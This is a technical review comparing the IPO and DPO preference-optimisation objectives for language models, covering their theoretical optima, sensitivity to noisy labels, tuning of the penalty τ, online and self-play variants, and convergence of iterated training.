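| y₂ | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.3775 |
| y₃ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.4375 |
| y₄ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.6875 |

They report that at τ = 0.1, IPO picks y₄, which beats every alternative, while DPO picks y₁. They attribute DPO's choice to y₁'s 99% win rate against y₂, which heavily skews DPO towards y₁.

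If the data cover all pairs equally, this can't be DPO's optimum. The fourth response, y₄, has the highest average win rate, so it must also have the highest Bradley-Terry score. With y₄'s score set to 0, the numerical solution is −0.85 for y₁, −1.11 for y₃ and −1.37 for y₂. The 99% figure has little influence because the fit only has to match y₁'s average win rate. The fitted scores imply that y₁ beats y₂, y₃ and y₄ 63%, 56% and 30% of the time, which gives the same average as the true rates of 99%, 25% and 25%.

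The optimal policies are then:

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO, τ = 1 | 25% | 22% | 23% | 30% |
| DPO, τ = 1 | 21% | 13% | 16% | 50% |
| IPO, τ = 0.1 | 12% | 4% | 6% | 78% |
| DPO, τ = 0.1 | 0.02% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 99.98% |

The logit version of the general objective gives extra weight to a 99% win rate, but it also favours y₄, whose log-odds average 0.82, compared with 0.60 for y₁.

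Azar and colleagues don't state how they drew the pairs for this run, and the pairing could account for their result. Changing the sampling distribution alone wouldn't produce it, because DPO and IPO rank the responses in the same order whenever both responses in a pair are drawn independently from the same distribution. But if the dataset compares y₁ with y₂ a hundred times as often as any other pair, DPO's optimum at τ = 0.1 makes y₁ between five and six times as likely as y₄, while IPO's makes y₄ slightly more likely than y₁. Such a dataset would be an odd test of the two objectives, because it breaks the independence condition in IPO's derivation.

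The example therefore shows that DPO and IPO differ in how strongly they favour the winner, but not that they value responses differently when the data meet IPO's assumptions. DPO ignores τ only when the recorded labels are one-sided. None of these preferences is unanimous, so DPO's optimal probability for y₄ still changes with τ, from nearly 100% at τ = 0.1 to 50% at τ = 1 and 27% at τ = 10.

### One target for every pair

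When a pair has a single label, IPO's target margin is 0.5/τ, whether raters were nearly split or nearly unanimous. With only two possible responses, IPO's own objective gives a margin of 0.05/τ when 55% of raters prefer the winner and 0.45/τ when 95% do, so the target is ten times too high in the first case and about right in the second. With many responses, the target can also be too low, because two responses' average win rates can differ by almost 1, which makes the correct margin almost 1/τ.

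Several later methods set a separate margin for each pair. *AMaPO* (2025) contrasts DPO with an offset, which takes each pair's margin from the difference between two scores given by an external reward model, with IPO, which has one adjustable number for the whole dataset. Separate margins address the objection, but labels don't record the strength of a preference, so this method relies on more judgement than IPO does, in the form of a reward model that someone had to train.

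A single label carries no more information about preference strength under DPO than under IPO, because DPO's loss is the same function of h for every pair.

### Pairs that stay in the wrong order

A policy can reach zero IPO loss on a pair and still give the rejected response more often than the preferred one. The trained policy's log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one equal the reference policy's log-odds plus h, and at zero loss h is exactly 1/(2τ). *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* states as a proposition that if the reference policy favours the rejected response by more than 1/(2τ) in log-probability, a policy with zero loss must also favour the rejected response.

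At τ = 0.1 the target is 5. If the reference policy gives the rejected response a log-probability 8 higher than the preferred one, the preferred response starts out about 3,000 times less likely and is still about 20 times less likely once training reaches the target. Gaps of this size are plausible for language models, because a response's log-probability is the sum over all its tokens, so small differences add up. The paper suggests either a target large enough to overcome the largest gap or a separate margin for each pair that depends on the reference policy. With the first option, overcoming a gap of 50 would require τ below 0.01, which weakens the penalty on every other pair as well.

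DPO has no such limit in theory, since h can grow without bound. But when the gap is large, the loss must become very small before the order changes. At τ = 0.1, a gap of 8 requires a loss of 0.37 or less, compared with 0.69 at the start of training, and a gap of 50 requires 0.007. In the paper's run on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked training pairs by the point of lowest validation loss, after which the model began to overfit. DPO's advantage over IPO here is therefore mostly theoretical, because training doesn't reach the optimum.

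Finished models show the same pattern. On a set of pairs with several human ratings each, Zephyr-7B-DPO gave the preferred response the higher probability only 42% of the time, or 54% after adjusting for length. Perfect optimisation of the DPO objective would have given at least 86% on either measure.

Ranking a pair in the wrong order isn't clearly a fault. Every extra token lowers a response's probability, so a model that usually answers well can still give a long, careful answer a lower probability than a short, poor one. The paper finds that ranking accuracy and win rate rise together early in DPO training, but later accuracy keeps rising while the win rate falls. It doesn't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. A KL penalty is also meant to keep the policy near the reference policy even where the labels disagree with the reference, so leaving some pairs in the wrong order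 can be the intended result.

### Probability outside the pair

Both losses depend only on the responses in the dataset, so a policy can meet IPO's target on every pair while moving probability to text that appears in no pair. Tang and colleagues attribute this to how the losses penalise differences from the reference policy. The h² term penalises them on recorded responses. They show that the KL penalty has the same gradient, up to a constant factor, as a similar squared term computed on responses sampled from the current policy.

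In a small example where the policy is a copy of the reference distribution shifted sideways, the squared penalty has several local minima far from zero shift. Training could therefore settle at one of them without reducing the KL divergence.

They then trained a summarisation model with the squared loss and tracked the squared penalty and the KL divergence. When β was large, the two rose together. When β was small, the penalty grew quickly and predicted the KL divergence poorly. Even where they rose together, their values differed, with the penalty going from roughly 0.03 to 3 and the KL divergence from roughly 0.3 to 30. IPO's τ therefore directly controls the margins on recorded pairs, but it controls the policy's overall distance from the reference only indirectly, and does so best when that distance is small.

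### Prompts that need no correction

A reference policy usually handles some prompts well and others badly. Ideally, preference training would improve the policy on the weak prompts and leave it unchanged on the strong ones. Hu and colleagues proved in 2024 that neither DPO nor IPO can do this. If training brings the policy closer to the ideal on the weak prompts, it must move it away from the ideal on the strong ones. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) restates the theorem for almost any definition of a good policy, provided that policy gives every response a nonzero probability. The theorem covers every loss on the pair that never rises and then falls again, including the whole family described by Tang and colleagues.

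Suppose the ideal policy gives two responses in the same proportions as raters prefer them, and that on each of two prompts, 73% of raters prefer one response to the other. The reference policy already gives the preferred response 73% of the time on the first prompt, but only 20% of the time on the second. The optimal h depends on the raters' preferences and τ, but not on the reference policy, so both prompts get the same shift in log-odds. A shift of about 2.4 moves the second prompt from 20% to the ideal 73%, but it also moves the first from 73% to 97%. IPO produces this shift at a τ of about 0.10 and DPO at about 0.42, so the two methods give identical results here.

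A larger τ protects the strong prompt but leaves the weak one uncorrected. At τ = 1, IPO moves the strong prompt to 77% and the weak one to 24%, while DPO moves them to 88% and 40%. IPO does less damage at the same τ because it makes a smaller change everywhere.

The 2024 paper proves that IPO's optimum moves towards always giving the best response as the penalty weakens. This holds even when the labels are one-sided, a case that the paper's result for DPO excludes. Neither method ends at the policy that matches the raters' proportions. In a test where those proportions were 60%, 30% and 10%, both methods converged to giving only the first response when the penalty was close to zero.

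Hu and colleagues' loss, TYPO, did converge to the proportions. It compares the policy's own odds between two responses directly with the raters' choices, and adds a separate penalty for moving away from the reference policy. When the reference policy already matches the raters, both terms are at their minimum and training leaves the policy unchanged. TYPO still needs labelled pairs for the comparison, but the penalty can also use unrated responses.

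How serious this objection is depends on what preference training is for. If 73% of raters prefer one answer, a developer may want an assistant that gives it 97% of the time, and would then see the change on the strong prompt as an improvement. If the answers reflect differences in taste or opinion, the same change removes most of the minority's preferred responses. RLHF has the same optimum as DPO when Bradley-Terry holds, so it makes the same change. The problem therefore comes from combining a reward with a KL penalty, and it predates both the DPO and IPO losses.

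## Does IPO beat DPO on language models?

When researchers tune IPO and DPO separately, the two methods score almost the same. IPO has won by wide margins in some comparisons at fixed settings, most notably when many labels are wrong, but part of that lead may come from the choice of τ.

### Results after tuning

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, trained five models with eight preference losses and searched for the best settings for each loss. On the Llama and Mistral models, they tried six values of τ for DPO and six for IPO, each with three or four learning rates. Their experiments took about 651 GPU-days in total.

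For general instruction following, the models learned first from about 208,000 demonstrations and then from 61,135 preference pairs in UltraFeedback, a public dataset that GPT-4 labelled. Summarisation and mathematics had their own datasets. These are the results for which both scores are available:

| Model and test | Before preference training | DPO | IPO | Best τ for DPO | Best τ for IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
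| Llama 3.2 3B, summaries | 35.6% | 91.2% | 91.4% | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ArenaHard | 2.6% | 19.0% | 19.1% | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, mathematics | 22.2% | 30.2% | 30.0% | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, mathematics | 24.0% | 32.8% | 32.3% | 0.05 | 0.005 |

In the first row, GPT-4o compared each model's summaries of 500 Reddit posts with reference summaries. ArenaHard also uses a language model as judge, on difficult prompts. The mathematics scores are the average share of correct answers on six benchmarks, so they don't depend on a judge's preferences. The largest gap in the table is half a percentage point, on the 14B model, where repeated runs of each method varied by about 0.3 points. On AlpacaEval 2, which also uses a judge, IPO scored highest of the eight losses on Mistral 7B after a correction for judges' bias towards long answers.

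IPO and DPO share a property that mattered more. Both depend only on the difference between two responses, as do two of the other losses. The remaining four push the preferred response up and the rejected one down separately. On Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, every loss in the first group beat every loss in the second. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that earlier claims to have found the best loss often depended on details of the set-up. These include the claims for SimPO, a 2024 method that needs no reference policy.

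The best τ was smaller for IPO than for DPO in all six of their set-ups, by a factor of 2 to 10. The geometric mean of these factors is about 5.6, not far from the factor of 4 that separates the two losses near h = 0. Comparing the two losses at the same τ therefore usually leaves at least one badly tuned.

These values may also explain why IPO's advantage on bandit problems is missing here. On those problems, the advantage was clear when the penalty was strong, but at τ = 0.1 IPO's policy was already nearly as extreme as DPO's. The best τ for IPO on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B was 0.001, which sets the target margin at 500. With a target that high, IPO probably spends most of a single pass through the data widening the margin, as DPO does.

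Gorbatovski and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations used for training. With about 10% of the demonstrations, every method reached at least 95% of the score it got with all of them. DPO and IPO did better than the other methods when there were very few demonstrations. The number of preference pairs stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't show whether IPO needs fewer labels than DPO.

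### Summing or averaging over tokens

The penalty in IPO training can differ greatly between two papers that both report τ = 0.1, because software differs in how it computes the log-probability of a response. IPO's derivation uses the sum of the log-probabilities of the response's tokens, but some software divides this sum by the number of tokens.

The difference became known in early 2024, when Hugging Face compared DPO, IPO and KTO, a method that learns from single responses marked as good or bad. Its engineers trained two 7-billion-parameter models at ten values of τ from 0.01 to 0.9. IPO did poorly at first. After consulting IPO's inventors, the engineers changed the IPO loss in TRL, Hugging Face's training library, to average over tokens instead of summing. When they repeated the experiments, IPO performed about as well as DPO. TRL's documentation likewise describes an average for IPO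 and a sum for DPO.

When τ = 0.1, the target is 5. If both responses in a pair have the same length and the preferred one gains as much log-probability as the rejected one loses, the log-probability of each must change by 2.5 to reach the target.

- With sums, a response of 20 tokens reaches the target when each token's log-probability moves by 0.125. A response of 400 tokens needs only 0.006 per token.
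- With averages, each token must move by 2.5 on average, whatever the length. The total margin is then 100 for the short pair and 2,000 for the long one.

In general, if both responses have n tokens, the averaged loss is

(h/n − 1/(2τ))² = (1/n²) · (h − n/(2τ))².

Averaging log-probabilities over a response's n tokens gives the ordinary IPO loss with τ/n in place of τ and a smaller weight on the pair. For a pair of 400-token responses, the penalty is therefore 400 times weaker than it would be with summed log-probabilities at the same τ. The best τ for Llama 3.1 8B with summed log-probabilities, 0.001, corresponds to 0.4 with averaged ones at that length.

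When token terms are summed, tiny changes per token can push a long response far past its target, and the squared error then gives that pair a large influence on training. Averaging reduces this effect, but it also weakens the connection to the original objective because it makes the penalty depend on length. When the two responses differ in length, each token of the shorter one counts for more, so no single change of τ makes the averaged and summed losses equivalent.

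When log-probabilities are averaged over tokens, it may also be impossible to reach the target just by making the preferred response more likely. A token's log-probability can't rise above zero, so if the preferred response starts at an average of −1, it can gain at most 1 per token. If the target is 5, the rejected response must then lose at least 4 per token, which makes each of its tokens at least about 55 times less likely on average.

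Gorbatovski and colleagues used sums for both DPO and IPO, so their values of τ follow the original derivation and would be poor starting points for someone using TRL's averaged version.

### What happens when labels are flipped

IPO beat DPO most clearly in an experiment with deliberately reversed preference labels. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, reversed 20% or 40% of the labels in two datasets, HH (dialogues) and TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts). They trained two small models for three passes through the data. GPT-5 then compared each trained model's responses with those of the same model before preference training. The table gives the trained model's win rate for each percentage of reversed labels.

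| Model and dataset | DPO: 0%, 20%, 40% flipped | IPO: 0%, 20%, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HH | 85.4, 80.4, 69.8 | 85.6, 89.3, 80.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, TL;DR | 72.2, 64.6, 56.1 | 86.5, 80.3, 69.3 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, HH | 75.4, 68.2, 58.2 | 71.7, 68.7, 63.3 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, TL;DR | 73.9, 65.4, 54.5 | 82.1, 78.9, 67.1 |

With 40% of labels flipped, IPO beats DPO in every row, by 5 to 13 points. On the dialogues, this does look like resistance to noise. As more labels are flipped, IPO goes from level with DPO to 10 points ahead on Llama, and from almost 4 points behind to 5 ahead on Qwen.

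The summarisation results are less convincing. With Llama, IPO already leads DPO by 14 points with no labels flipped. When 40% are flipped, IPO loses 17 points and DPO loses 16, so most of IPO's lead on this task must come from something other than robustness to flipped labels.

Tuning is a likely explanation for the 14-point gap between DPO and IPO in Wang and colleagues' study. They write that they searched for the best hyperparameters for each baseline, but their appendix fixes τ at 0.1 for dialogue and 0.5 for summaries, and lists no search for DPO or IPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained the same Llama model on TL;DR and found that DPO worked best at 0.05, a tenth of the value Wang and colleagues used for summaries. With tuning, DPO and IPO were only 0.2 points apart. The two studies used different judges and opponents, so one can't compare their win rates directly, but the much smaller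 gap is still evidence that tuning matters.

Wang and colleagues used TRL and don't specify whether their IPO loss sums or averages log-probabilities over tokens. If they used the library's averaged version, IPO had a much weaker penalty than DPO at the same nominal τ. They also ran larger models on UltraFeedback without flipping any labels. IPO beat DPO by 7.3 points on Llama 3.1 8B (72.7% to 65.4%), but by only 1.5 on Qwen 3 8B. Those runs used the same fixed τ of 0.1.

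They attribute DPO's weakness to its gradient being largest on badly misranked pairs, which are often the mislabelled ones. This can't explain IPO's advantage, because IPO's gradient on such pairs keeps growing as the margin becomes more negative. IPO's finite target is a better candidate, because it limits how far the policy can follow any label. The experiment didn't vary τ, so it can't separate this effect from the effect of a better-chosen penalty.

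Losses designed for noisy labels did even better than IPO. On Llama, averaged over both datasets and all noise levels, IPO won 81.8% of comparisons and DPO won 71.4%. One of the noisy-label losses, UDPO, which Wang and colleagues derived from an assumed rate of label flipping, won 85.9%. However, they tuned UDPO's extra parameter separately at each noise level.

### Could IPO make cheaper labels usable?

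Random flips have a simple effect on IPO's objective. Suppose that a fraction η of labels is reversed, regardless of which responses are in the pair. The probability p that a response wins becomes

(1 − η)p + η(1 − p) = (1 − 2η)p + η.

Flipping a fraction η of the labels multiplies the differences between the responses' average win rates by 1 − 2η and leaves their order unchanged. IPO's optimal margins shrink by the same factor, so the optimum is the same as with clean labels and a larger penalty, τ/(1 − 2η). At τ = 0.1, flipping 20% of labels is equivalent to raising τ to about 0.17, and flipping 40% to raising it to 0.5.

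This could help explain the odd result in the first row of the table, where IPO's win rate rises from 85.6% to 89.3% after a fifth of the labels are reversed. If the original penalty was too weak, the reversed labels would have strengthened it. Chance differences between training runs could also explain the rise.

With unlimited data, a developer who knew η could therefore undo the effect of the flipped labels by lowering τ. With limited data, the developer would also need more labels, because flipping shrinks the difference they are meant to measure while each label remains about as random as before. When raters are close to evenly split, reaching the same precision takes about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels, which is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%. So labels with 20% random errors save money only if they cost less than about 36% as much as clean ones.

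Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that 20% to 40% of the pairs in typical preference datasets are noisy. If 20% of labels are already wrong, reversing a random 40% brings the total to 44%, close to the 50% at which labels carry no information. The IPO models still won most of their comparisons at this level, which suggests that training can extract a useful signal from very poor labels when there are enough of them.

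The errors in cheap labels are rarely random, though. A careless annotator may choose almost at random on some pairs, but a model acting as judge may consistently favour long or confident answers. Such a bias changes the average win rates, and IPO will then make long or confident answers more likely, as if people preferred them. Neither a smaller τ nor more labels from the same judge can correct this, which is why the framework for biased AI feedback also needs some human labels.

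Wang and colleagues also ran one test with less uniform errors, where labels were more likely to be flipped for pairs with similar reward scores. With an average of 40% flipped, DPO's win rate on Qwen fell to 56.4%, compared with 68.0% for UDPO. They didn't include IPO in that test. The evidence for pairing IPO with cheaper labels therefore comes from tests with random errors, at one value of τ per dataset, in models of up to 3 billion parameters.

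### When a wider margin makes the model worse

Even with good labels, a policy can improve on its training objective while its answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. They first studied it in detail in RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues later found a similar pattern in methods without a separate reward model, once the policy had moved far enough from the reference.

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the point at which this happens. They trained an unreleased 7B model and Cohere's 35B Command R with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, trying six settings for each. Every 50 steps, they recorded the policy's log-probabilities for held-out preferred and rejected responses. They also had the policy answer 433 prompts and used a reward model to estimate how often its answers would beat those of GPT-3.5-Turbo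 and other models.

Performance peaked at intermediate values of both the probability given to preferred responses and the gap between preferred and rejected ones. Under both DPO and IPO, runs with very wide gaps began to get worse after about 1,000 steps, roughly halfway through a single pass over UltraFeedback's 62,600 pairs in batches of 32. The models had not yet seen any pair twice, so repeated training on the same labels can't be the cause.

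Shi and colleagues investigated the problem by tracking the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, which is high when their probabilities are similar. At first, training lowers the probability of the tokens in the preferred responses, which were initially the most likely, so the probabilities of close alternatives catch up. Entropy rises, answers become more varied, and the estimated win rate improves. Later, some of the alternatives become more likely than the original tokens and start to dominate. Entropy falls again, and under DPO and IPO the win rate often starts to fall at about the same time. Shi and colleagues suggest stopping training when entropy falls.

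Making responses more varied can reduce factual recall. Models that gave preferred responses a higher probability scored better on two sets of trivia and search questions. The best point to stop training may therefore depend on whether a developer wants accurate recall or better answers to open-ended prompts.

IPO has this problem too, because its loss, like DPO's, depends only on the margin and not on how likely the two responses are. A larger τ can help by keeping the target margin small, but a developer has to find a suitable value by testing the model's answers, as with DPO.

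A more direct remedy is to add a term to the loss that rewards a high probability for the preferred response. According to Shi and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron did this. When Shi and colleagues tested the extra term with DPO, it made little difference if it was too weak to change that probability, and could hurt performance if it raised the probability too far.

### IPO in released models

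Benchmark scores give developers little reason to replace a working DPO recipe with IPO. Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the well-known models trained with DPO "or its variants", a phrase too broad to show whether any of them used IPO. Shi and colleagues, most of whom worked at Cohere, a commercial laboratory, tried IPO on a 35-billion-parameter model, but they were comparing losses, not developing a recipe for a released product.

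## What happens when IPO trains on the model's own responses?

Ordinary IPO trains on a fixed dataset of preference pairs. As the policy changes, the responses in the dataset become less like those it would now generate, and probability can shift towards responses that no label covers. Online IPO addresses this by sampling new pairs from the current policy throughout training, so it needs a judge that can label them as they are generated. This also changes the objective, because a response's average win rate is now measured against the policy's current responses.

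### One step of online IPO

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* introduced the method. At each step, the current policy writes two responses to every prompt in a batch. A preference judge reads them and estimates p, the probability that the first is better. The IPO loss then applies in both orders, weighted by that estimate:

p · (h − 1/(2τ))² + (1 − p) · (h + 1/(2τ))².

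Here h is the log-ratio margin of the first response over the second. After each gradient step, the policy generates new responses for the next one. The gradient accounts for how likely the policy is to produce the current two responses, but not for how the update will change the responses it generates later.

The weighted loss is lowest at h = (p − ½)/τ, so a stronger preference gets a larger target. This resolves the objection that IPO sets the same target for every pair, provided the judge's probabilities are accurate. Online IPO also draws both responses independently from one distribution, a condition that many preference datasets violate.

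### Why the policy ends up playing against itself

Offline IPO's best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(a(y)/τ), where a(y) is the average win rate against the sampling distribution μ. In online IPO, μ is the policy itself. Training can come to rest only at a policy that satisfies

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(p(y beats π)/τ) / Z,

where p(y beats π) is the probability that y beats a response drawn from π. The policy appears on both sides, so one can't simply read off the answer from the reference policy and the preferences.

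The equation describes the solution of a two-player game. Each player chooses a policy and receives the probability that its response wins, minus τ times its own KL divergence from the reference policy, plus τ times its opponent's. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing its policy alone. If the opponent's policy is fixed, its KL divergence is constant, and the rest of the player's payoff is IPO's original objective with the opponent as μ. IPO's formula therefore gives the best reply to any opponent. A policy that satisfies the equation is the best reply to itself, so the players are at a Nash equilibrium when both adopt it.

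The paper also proves that the expected gradient of online IPO points in the same direction as that of self-play, in which a policy improves its payoff against a frozen copy of itself. IPO's estimate of that direction should be less noisy, because it adjusts the probabilities of both responses in each comparison, while the plain form of self-play adjusts only one.

Training on its own responses can change which response the policy favours. In the earlier example, 55% of raters prefer A to B, 55% prefer A to C, and 95% prefer B to C. With a uniform reference policy, uniform sampling and τ = 0.1, offline IPO produces a policy that gives B 71% of the time and A 26%, although a majority prefers A to each of the others. At the equilibrium of online IPO, A rises to 54% and B falls to 41%. B's average was high because it usually beats C, and those wins have little weight once the policy rarely writes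 C. A overtakes B only if the penalty is weak. When τ is above about 0.18, the policy still writes C often enough to keep B ahead.

Online DPO lacks this link to the game. When there are only two responses, the game's equilibrium is a resting point of online DPO only if raters are indifferent between them. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, the RLHF solution is a resting point of both online and offline DPO.

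### Nash-MD and IPO-MD

Munos and colleagues had already designed a method for this game in 2023, called Nash-MD (MD stands for mirror descent, an optimisation technique). The current policy writes one response, and its opponent's response comes from a mixture of the current and reference policies:

mixture(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−m) · π_ref(y)^m.

The symbol ∝ means that one rescales the right-hand side so that the probabilities add up to 1. m sets the weight of the reference policy. With m = 0, the opponent is the current policy, so Nash-MD becomes self-play and has the same expected direction as online IPO. With m = 1, the opponent is always the reference policy.

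IPO-MD draws both responses from this mixture, has the judge label them, and applies the IPO loss to the current policy. For m between 0 and 1, its updates differ from those of Nash-MD because the two methods average over different responses, but both converge to the same policy, the best reply to the mixture.

This policy is generally not an equilibrium of the original game, but the mixture is the equilibrium of the same game with a larger penalty, τ/(1 − m). Raising the formula for the best reply to the power 1 − m and multiplying by π_ref^m gives, up to rescaling, π_ref · exp((1 − m) · p(y beats mixture)/τ), which is the equilibrium equation for the larger penalty. With τ = 1 and m = 0.125, IPO-MD therefore trains a best reply to the equilibrium policy at τ = 1.14, which stays slightly closer to π_ref than the equilibrium policy at τ = 1.

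Sampling from the exact mixture would require a sum over every possible text. The software instead mixes the two models' scores for each next token and samples one token at a time, which only approximates the exact mixture.

### The summarisation experiments

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* used a trained preference model to label pairs of responses. The preference model had 3 billion parameters and was trained on 92,820 human comparisons of Reddit summaries from an OpenAI dataset. It then labelled pairs of news article summaries written by a policy with 770 million parameters. A full run of 30,000 steps, with 32 prompts per step, produces 960,000 labelled pairs, about ten for every comparison in the preference model's training data. No person had to label the new pairs, but the preference model extrapolated each label from earlier human choices.

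PaLM 2, a Google language model, then compared the methods' summaries on 2,000 prompts at a time. Each method ran with three random seeds. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the method in each row, with every method in its online form:

| | Against DPO | Against SLiC | Against Nash-MD | Against RL baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | 60.8% | 60.8% | 62.1% | 79.1% |
| IPO-MD | 60.0% | 59.4% | 60.8% | 77.8% |

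Online IPO won 51.5% of comparisons with IPO-MD, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so the experiment shows no benefit from the mixture. The lead over DPO is more impressive because the search covered five values of τ for each method, from 0.1 to 10. The best τ was 1 for IPO and 5 for DPO, a ratio close to the factor of 4 between their penalties near h = 0. SLiC did best at 10, the top of the range, so a larger value might have improved it. The last column probably overstates the new methods' performance, because the experimenters chose each method's settings and stopping point by how well it did against the RL baseline.

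The result for Nash-MD is harder to interpret. In theory, it has the same fixed point as IPO-MD when both use the same τ and m, but its best τ was 0.008, compared with 1 for IPO-MD. The two runs were therefore approaching different policies, unless their implementations scaled log-probabilities differently. A gap of this kind could arise if one implementation averaged log-probabilities over tokens and the other summed them.

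The online versions of IPO and DPO also clearly outperformed the offline ones. The paper warns that the set-up strongly favours online methods, since the starting policy could already write good summaries. The extra computation also matters, since online runs used 16 chips and offline runs used eight. All this evidence comes from one task and one small policy.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) later applied IPO-MD to two models with opposing goals. An attacker learned to reword requests so that a defender would misjudge them, while the defender learned to answer harmless requests and deflect harmful ones. A prompted language model labelled the pairs, and a moving average of each model's weights stood in for the mixture policy. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the success rate of a standard set of attacks fell from 31.6% to 4.7%,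 the same rate as with a DPO version of the method.

### How the choice of opponents changes the ranking

Online IPO changes the sampling distribution at every step, so it matters how much that distribution can affect the result. Chen and colleagues studied this by treating IPO as a voting rule that turns raters' pairwise preferences into a ranking of responses.

In voting theory, a Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to each of the others. IPO ranks responses by average win rate, which is called the Borda score when all opponents are equally common. This ranking can put a Condorcet winner second, as in the A, B and C example, and no fixed sampling distribution prevents this for every set of preferences.

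A sampling distribution chosen to suit the preferences can put the Condorcet winner first. Suppose nearly all opponents are copies of the winner. Its average win probability is then about one half, because it is mostly compared with itself, and every other response averages less than one half. The same idea works when there is no single winner. The Smith set is the smallest group of responses whose members each beat every response outside the group, and under some sampling distribution all its members rank above all other responses. Finding such a distribution requires some knowledge of the preferences, but Chen and colleagues argue that people and well-trained models already tend to produce better responses more often.

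Getting the whole ranking right is harder. Suppose response A beats B 55% of the time, C 80% and D 60%; B beats C 95% and D 75%; and C beats D 60%. Majorities then rank the responses A, B, C, D. To rank A above B, the sampling distribution must draw A and B combined more than three times as often as C and D combined. To rank C above D, it must draw C and D combined more than twice as often as A and B combined. No distribution can do both. For some other preferences, changing the sampling distribution alone can move the best response to any position except last.

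These reversals can't happen when preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The higher-ranked of two responses then beats any opponent at least as often as the other does, so its average win rate is at least as high under any sampling distribution. Bradley-Terry preferences are always strongly transitive.

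Sampling still affects the size of the gaps. Suppose two good responses have Bradley-Terry scores of 1 and 0 and all the others score −3. Both good responses beat the poor ones more than 95% of the time, so comparisons with poor responses hardly separate them. The good responses' average win rates differ by 0.05 if 90% of opponents are poor, and by 0.21 if only 10% are. Starting from equal reference probabilities, IPO with τ = 0.1 would make the better response 1.6 times as likely as the other in the first case and about 8 times as likely in the second.

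Chen and colleagues prove that sampling higher-ranked responses more often widens the gaps in this way when there are a few good, reasonably distinct responses and a long tail of poor ones. A policy's samples shift like this as it improves, so on-policy training distinguishes better between good responses but also reduces variety. DPO's optimum is independent of the sampling distribution only when the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly.

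### Repeating the process

Developers may also train in rounds, using the model from one round to write responses for the next and sometimes as the new reference policy. Chen and colleagues describe this with two settings, each between 0 and 1:

- α (alpha) determines how far the reference policy follows the current model. The reference for the next round is proportional to π^α · π_ref^(1−α), where π_ref is the original reference. At α = 0 it never changes, and at α = 1 it is the model from the previous round.
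- λ (lambda) is the share of sampling that is on-policy. The rest comes from a fixed distribution, such as an old model.

Their analysis assumes that the preferences are known and that every round reaches IPO's exact optimum. The new policy is then

π_next(y) ∝ π(y)^α · π_ref(y)^(1−α) · exp(a(y)/τ),

with a(y) measured against the current sampling distribution. They write β for 1/τ. If the process settles, the policy is the same on both sides, and solving for it gives

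π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(a(y) / (τ(1 − α))).

Letting the reference follow the model therefore has the same effect on the final policy as reducing the penalty from τ to τ(1 − α). With α = 0.9 and τ = 1, the effective penalty is 0.1.

### When the policy goes round in circles

An equilibrium may exist without training ever reaching it. Consider three responses called Rock, Paper and Scissors, where Rock beats Scissors, Scissors beats Paper and Paper beats Rock, each 90% of the time. If the reference policy is uniform, the model gives each response a third of the time at equilibrium, for any τ.

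Now let α = 0 and λ = 1, so that the reference stays fixed and all sampling is on-policy. With τ = 0.1 and a policy that starts with slightly too much Rock, the rounds go as follows:

| Round | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 32% | 47% | 21% |
| 2 | 9% | 41% | 50% |
| 3 | 28% | 4% | 68% |
| 4 | 96% | 2% | 3% |
| 5 | 2% | 97% | under 1% |
| 6 | under 1% | 2% | 98% |

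Each round trains a policy that beats the previous one, and the policy eventually switches almost completely from one response to another. With τ = 0.5, a policy with the same starting point gets within one percentage point of the equilibrium after three rounds.

For cycles of this kind with a win probability of ½ + a, Chen and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unstable when

α² + a²λ² / (3τ²) > 1.

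In the example a is 0.4, so the rounds oscillate when τ is below 0.4/√3, or about 0.23. The condition always holds at α = 1 if any sampling is on-policy. For DPO the second term is 16 times as large, which raises the threshold for τ fourfold, to about 0.92.

They also give a condition that guarantees convergence from any starting policy, for any preferences:

α + λN / (2τ) < 1.

N is the spectral norm of the matrix made by subtracting one half from every win probability in the table of preferences. The spectral norm is the most that a matrix can stretch a vector. For the example, N is 0.69, so convergence is certain when τ is above about 0.35. When τ is between 0.23 and 0.35, a policy that starts close enough to the equilibrium will reach it, but the theorem doesn't cover policies that start further away.

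The guarantee requires a very strong penalty τ when there are many responses and little is known about the preferences. N can be as large as (K − 1)/2 for K responses, so with α = 0 and λ = 1, guaranteed convergence may require τ above 0.75 for four responses and about 250 for a thousand. A τ of 250 would leave the policy almost unchanged. The required τ is smaller if most pairs of responses are evenly matched.

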